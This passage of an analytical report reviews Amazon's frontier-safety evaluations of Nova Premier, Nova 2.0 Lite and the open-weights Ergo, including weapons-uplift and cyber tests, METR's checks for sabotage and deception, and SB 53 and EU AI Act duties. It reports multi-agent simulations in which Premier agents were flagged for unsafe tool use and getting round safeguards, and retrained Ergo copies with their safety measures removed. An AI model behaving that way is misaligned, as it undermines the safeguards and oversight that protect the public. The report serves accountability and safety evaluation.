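| Virology Capabilities Test | Solving problems in virology experiments | 15% | 30% | 29% |
| Cybench, unguided | 40 hacking puzzles | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Cybench, guided | The same puzzles with structured help | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

Both models are clearly better than Nova Pro at laboratory procedures. But the weapons and cyber thresholds concern what a model adds to publicly available tools, so an improvement on Amazon's previous model doesn't show how close either one is to a threshold.

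### Nova Premier

Amazon released Nova Premier on 30 April 2025 with a technical report and model card. The evaluation paper followed in July, more than two months later, and describes itself as the first "system-card-style disclosure" of how Premier performed against the thresholds. Amazon had promised some information about the evaluation with each launch. A short statement in the April report would be enough to keep that promise, but customers did not have the full account at launch.

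To test Premier for biological weapons risk, Amazon relied on Nemesys Insights, which chose 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems. Three experts scored each answer. Premier refused 17% of the prompts and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the remaining 78 directly, including 44 that the experts thought it should definitely have refused. On average, the direct answers scored 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

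Nemesys concluded that Premier "routinely displayed" a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the biological part of the threshold. This is a reasonable basis for placing the model below the threshold, because accurate but incomplete answers don't enable a novice to produce and deploy a weapon. Amazon's researchers summarised the evaluation as finding the model "safe for public release", which is more reassuring than what Nemesys concluded.

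Krishna and colleagues say their work on weapons included uplift studies, but the Nemesys exercise had no comparison group. The experts judged the model's answers and did not assess what people could do with them. Nemesys called the analysis limited and exploratory. The exercise's prompts covered only biology. For chemistry, Amazon reported multiple-choice scores, and it reported no separate results for radiological or nuclear weapons.

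Amazon's own security teams judged whether Premier crossed the cyber threshold, and the paper names no outside reviewer for that judgment. The teams tried to get Premier to help write malware that would evade detection, and to find flaws in old versions of open-source software. The paper gives no success rates for either exercise. The teams passed the model mainly because it refused or content filters intervened when the requests became more advanced.

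The filters also affected the hacking puzzles. In one, a filter blocked Premier after it had planned an attack but before it could write the final code. The researchers attributed several other failures to caution rather than a lack of knowledge. If they are right, the puzzle scores understate what Premier could do.

This makes the tests a poor maximal capability evaluation, because when a filter stops a model halfway through a test, the result doesn't show whether the model would have succeeded without the filter. Premier may have been far below the cyber threshold, but the tests are weaker evidence of that than they appear to be.

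The conclusion on automated AI research is the best supported of the three. Amazon tested Premier on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning engineering tasks. One task was to repair a deliberately damaged language model. Premier worked out much of the damaged model's structure from error messages, then submitted a file that crashed the scoring program. METR examined the records of six tasks, rescored Premier's work by hand, and found that every solution either didn't work or was much worse than the reference solution. A model that does poorly on individual engineering tasks cannot fully automate the development of frontier models.

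METR also looked for sabotage and deception in simulated research scenarios and found none. However, it noted that filters had been active and recommended repeating some of the trials with the safeguards turned off.

Amazon ran a further 100 simulations in which several copies of a model worked together or competed, and used other models to check for behaviour such as unsafe use of tools or getting round safeguards. These checks flagged 32.2% of the Premier agents, compared with 17.4% of the Nova Pro agents. Krishna and colleagues suggested that Premier was capable of more complex interactions, and reported that nothing they reviewed crossed a threshold. That is almost true by definition, since none of Amazon's thresholds concerns a model's tendency to break rules, so the framework required no response to Premier's higher rate.

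### Nova 2.0 Lite

Amazon announced four Nova 2 models on 2 December 2025. The paper on Nova 2.0 Lite is dated 27 January 2026, eight weeks later. It says Amazon will publish reports on other Nova models as they become generally available, which excludes models available only in preview.

The biggest improvement was in testing for weapons risks. Nemesys ran an uplift study with nearly 800 participants, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It concluded that Lite was below the threshold overall but gave people a "meaningful performance uplift" in the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. In response, Amazon strengthened its filters and monitoring for related topics.

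This is the clearest published case of a test result changing what Amazon did. It also shows how much depends on judgment, because Amazon's threshold requires "material" uplift and the researchers don't explain why "meaningful" uplift fell short. They may have had a good reason, since planning an attack is only part of producing and deploying a weapon. But they didn't publish the size of the effect or details of the comparison group. They also didn't report testing the new filters or say whether Amazon added them before or after the launch.

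Both models also outscored experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, and Krishna and colleagues should have discussed what that means. They report that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1%, while Lite scored 29% and Premier 30%. Answering questions about experiments is much easier than carrying them out, so the scores don't put either model over the threshold. But they suggest that Amazon can't rely on its models lacking specialist knowledge. Premier's score appeared only in the Lite paper, nine months after Premier's release.

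Lite's reported 7.5% improvement on the hacking puzzles is an improvement of 7.5 percentage points. Lite solved four times as many puzzles as its predecessors without help and twice as many with help, but the totals were still low and most of the gains came on easy puzzles.

Amazon then tested Lite in practice networks from Hack The Box, which provides realistic targets for security training. The testers let the model work alone, gave it more context where it failed, and finally had people work alongside it. They reported a marginal improvement in cloud security testing, "within 10% of human baseline", and no material help in finding and exploiting valuable new flaws. This is a better test than a set of puzzles because it includes people using the model. But the researchers again name no outside reviewer for the cyber results and don't say how many people took part.

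Lite made mistakes much like Premier's in automated research. In one RE-Bench task, it designed a series of model architectures but overlooked the need to train them. METR again judged the model below the threshold, mainly from transcripts and benchmark scores that Amazon supplied. Amazon also gave METR information to help rule out that poor testing had hidden much of Lite's ability. It gave METR an upper bound on how long it had used the model internally before release, which partly addresses the worry about internal use, but it didn't publish the figure.

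The Lite paper does not include the simulations in which Premier received so many flags. It doesn't explain why, or say whether the researchers followed METR's advice to repeat tests without safeguards.

Amazon didn't publish a pass mark for any test of either model. Amazon calls Nemesys and METR "independent auditors", and their agreement is stronger evidence than Amazon's word alone. But METR worked from material Amazon gave it, and neither organisation assessed the cyber threshold.

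By July 2026, Amazon was scaling back several Nova models, including Premier and Nova 2 Omni, to concentrate on a new frontier model effort, according to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026). Amazon had promised to report on some of these models.

### Ergo and open weights

Amazon designed Ergo, the open-weights model it released on 1 December 2026, for software engineering and long unsupervised tasks. Ergo scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 71.2%. On Amazon's private software tasks it scored 65.4%, well behind Astra's 80.8%. Finding and fixing bugs takes many of the skills needed to exploit them, so the cyber threshold is an obvious one to test, although coding scores don't measure dangerous capabilities.

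Amazon advertises Ergo as a "frontier" model and applied its framework to Nova 2.0 Lite, so it would be awkward for the company to argue that Ergo falls short of frontier AI, in the sense of the Seoul commitments, because the best closed models are better.

It is unclear whether Amazon tested Ergo against the three thresholds before releasing it. Ergo has model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and in the Bedrock documentation. Those cards are the natural place for the evaluation information Amazon promised to provide at launch. For an open model, the most useful detail would be whether testers tried to remove its safety training before evaluating it.

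Most of the safeguards in Amazon's framework depend on Amazon running the model. When someone uses Ergo through Bedrock, Amazon can filter the conversation, watch for suspicious activity and suspend the account. It can't do any of this when someone runs a downloaded copy. Amazon's measures against theft of the weights, the strongest part of its framework in outside scoring, also have no purpose once the weights are public.

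Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes its weights, so the refusals remain when the weights are released, but users can retrain the model to comply. Cornelißen (2026), in *Amazon Ergo*, reports that the licence allows fine-tuning but forbids deliberately bypassing the model's safety measures. The day after the release, versions altered to bypass those measures were circulating on Hugging Face. The licence gives Amazon grounds for a legal complaint against the people who made them, but it won't stop someone already planning a serious crime.

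Amazon also can't recall the model. If a study found that Ergo helped people plan a radiological attack, Amazon could improve the filters on Bedrock, as it did for Lite, but everyone who had downloaded the weights would keep the original. The developer therefore has to find the problem before release and account for better tools and training methods that users might develop later.

A sensible test for an open model would be to retrain it as a determined attacker might, then run the maximal capability evaluation on the result. If the retrained model crossed a threshold, only safeguards that survive downloading and retraining should count in the release decision. With current methods, that would probably mean not releasing the weights. Amazon's framework allows this approach but does not require it.

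One of two reasonable arguments that Ergo adds little danger is that few people own a computer that can run it. The smallest official version is 626 GB, and a suitable server costs $400,000 to $500,000, according to Gupta in *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*. That price would stop a hobbyist from running Ergo at home, but anyone can rent such a server by the hour.

The stronger argument is that people could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that beats Ergo on most of the public benchmarks Amazon reported. Because Amazon measures uplift against public tools, it could conclude that Ergo provides almost none. This is probably a fair account of how much difference the release makes today. But the argument holds only if the two models are similarly capable in the dangerous fields, which coding scores can't establish, and it depends on a baseline that moves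 as public tools improve.

### Revisions and new legal duties

Amazon called its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* "a living document" and promised to review it at least once a year, so the first review was due by February 2026. The Lite paper, published just before then, still cites the original version. Amazon does not appear to have published a revised version since, and the framework doesn't require it to. METR noted that some other developers had updated their policies by December 2025. Ergo gives Amazon a good reason to do the same.

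California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to have a safety framework and to publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks by the time they release a new frontier model. If the law covers a model, a paper published eight weeks after the launch is too late unless the company has already published a summary.

It is unclear whether the law covers Amazon's models. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advises companies to first check whether the law applies to them. Amazon easily exceeds the $500 million in annual revenue that defines a large developer, but a model counts as a frontier model only if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations.

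A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens (the fragments of text a model learns from). Ergo uses 55 billion parameters for each token, so it would reach the legal limit at about 300 trillion tokens:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 55 billion) ≈ 300 trillion

That is several times what developers of large open models reported using in 2025. The comparison is only a rough guide because later rounds of training also count towards the limit, but Ergo could well fall outside the law even though Amazon calls it a frontier model.

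Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced a separate document for the new law. Amazon does not appear to have published an equivalent. It may consider its existing framework sufficient or have concluded that none of its models is large enough for the law to apply.

The European Union sets a lower threshold. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training takes more than 10^25 operations, which Ergo would reach at about 30 trillion tokens. Companies that offer such models in the EU must assess and reduce the risks. Amazon offers Ergo there, and Cornelißen notes that Ergo's licence names a Luxembourg subsidiary as the contracting party for European users.

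The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. If Amazon has signed the code's safety chapter, it has agreed to give regulators a safety framework and a report on each model that poses systemic risk. If it hasn't, it still has to show in some other way that it complies.
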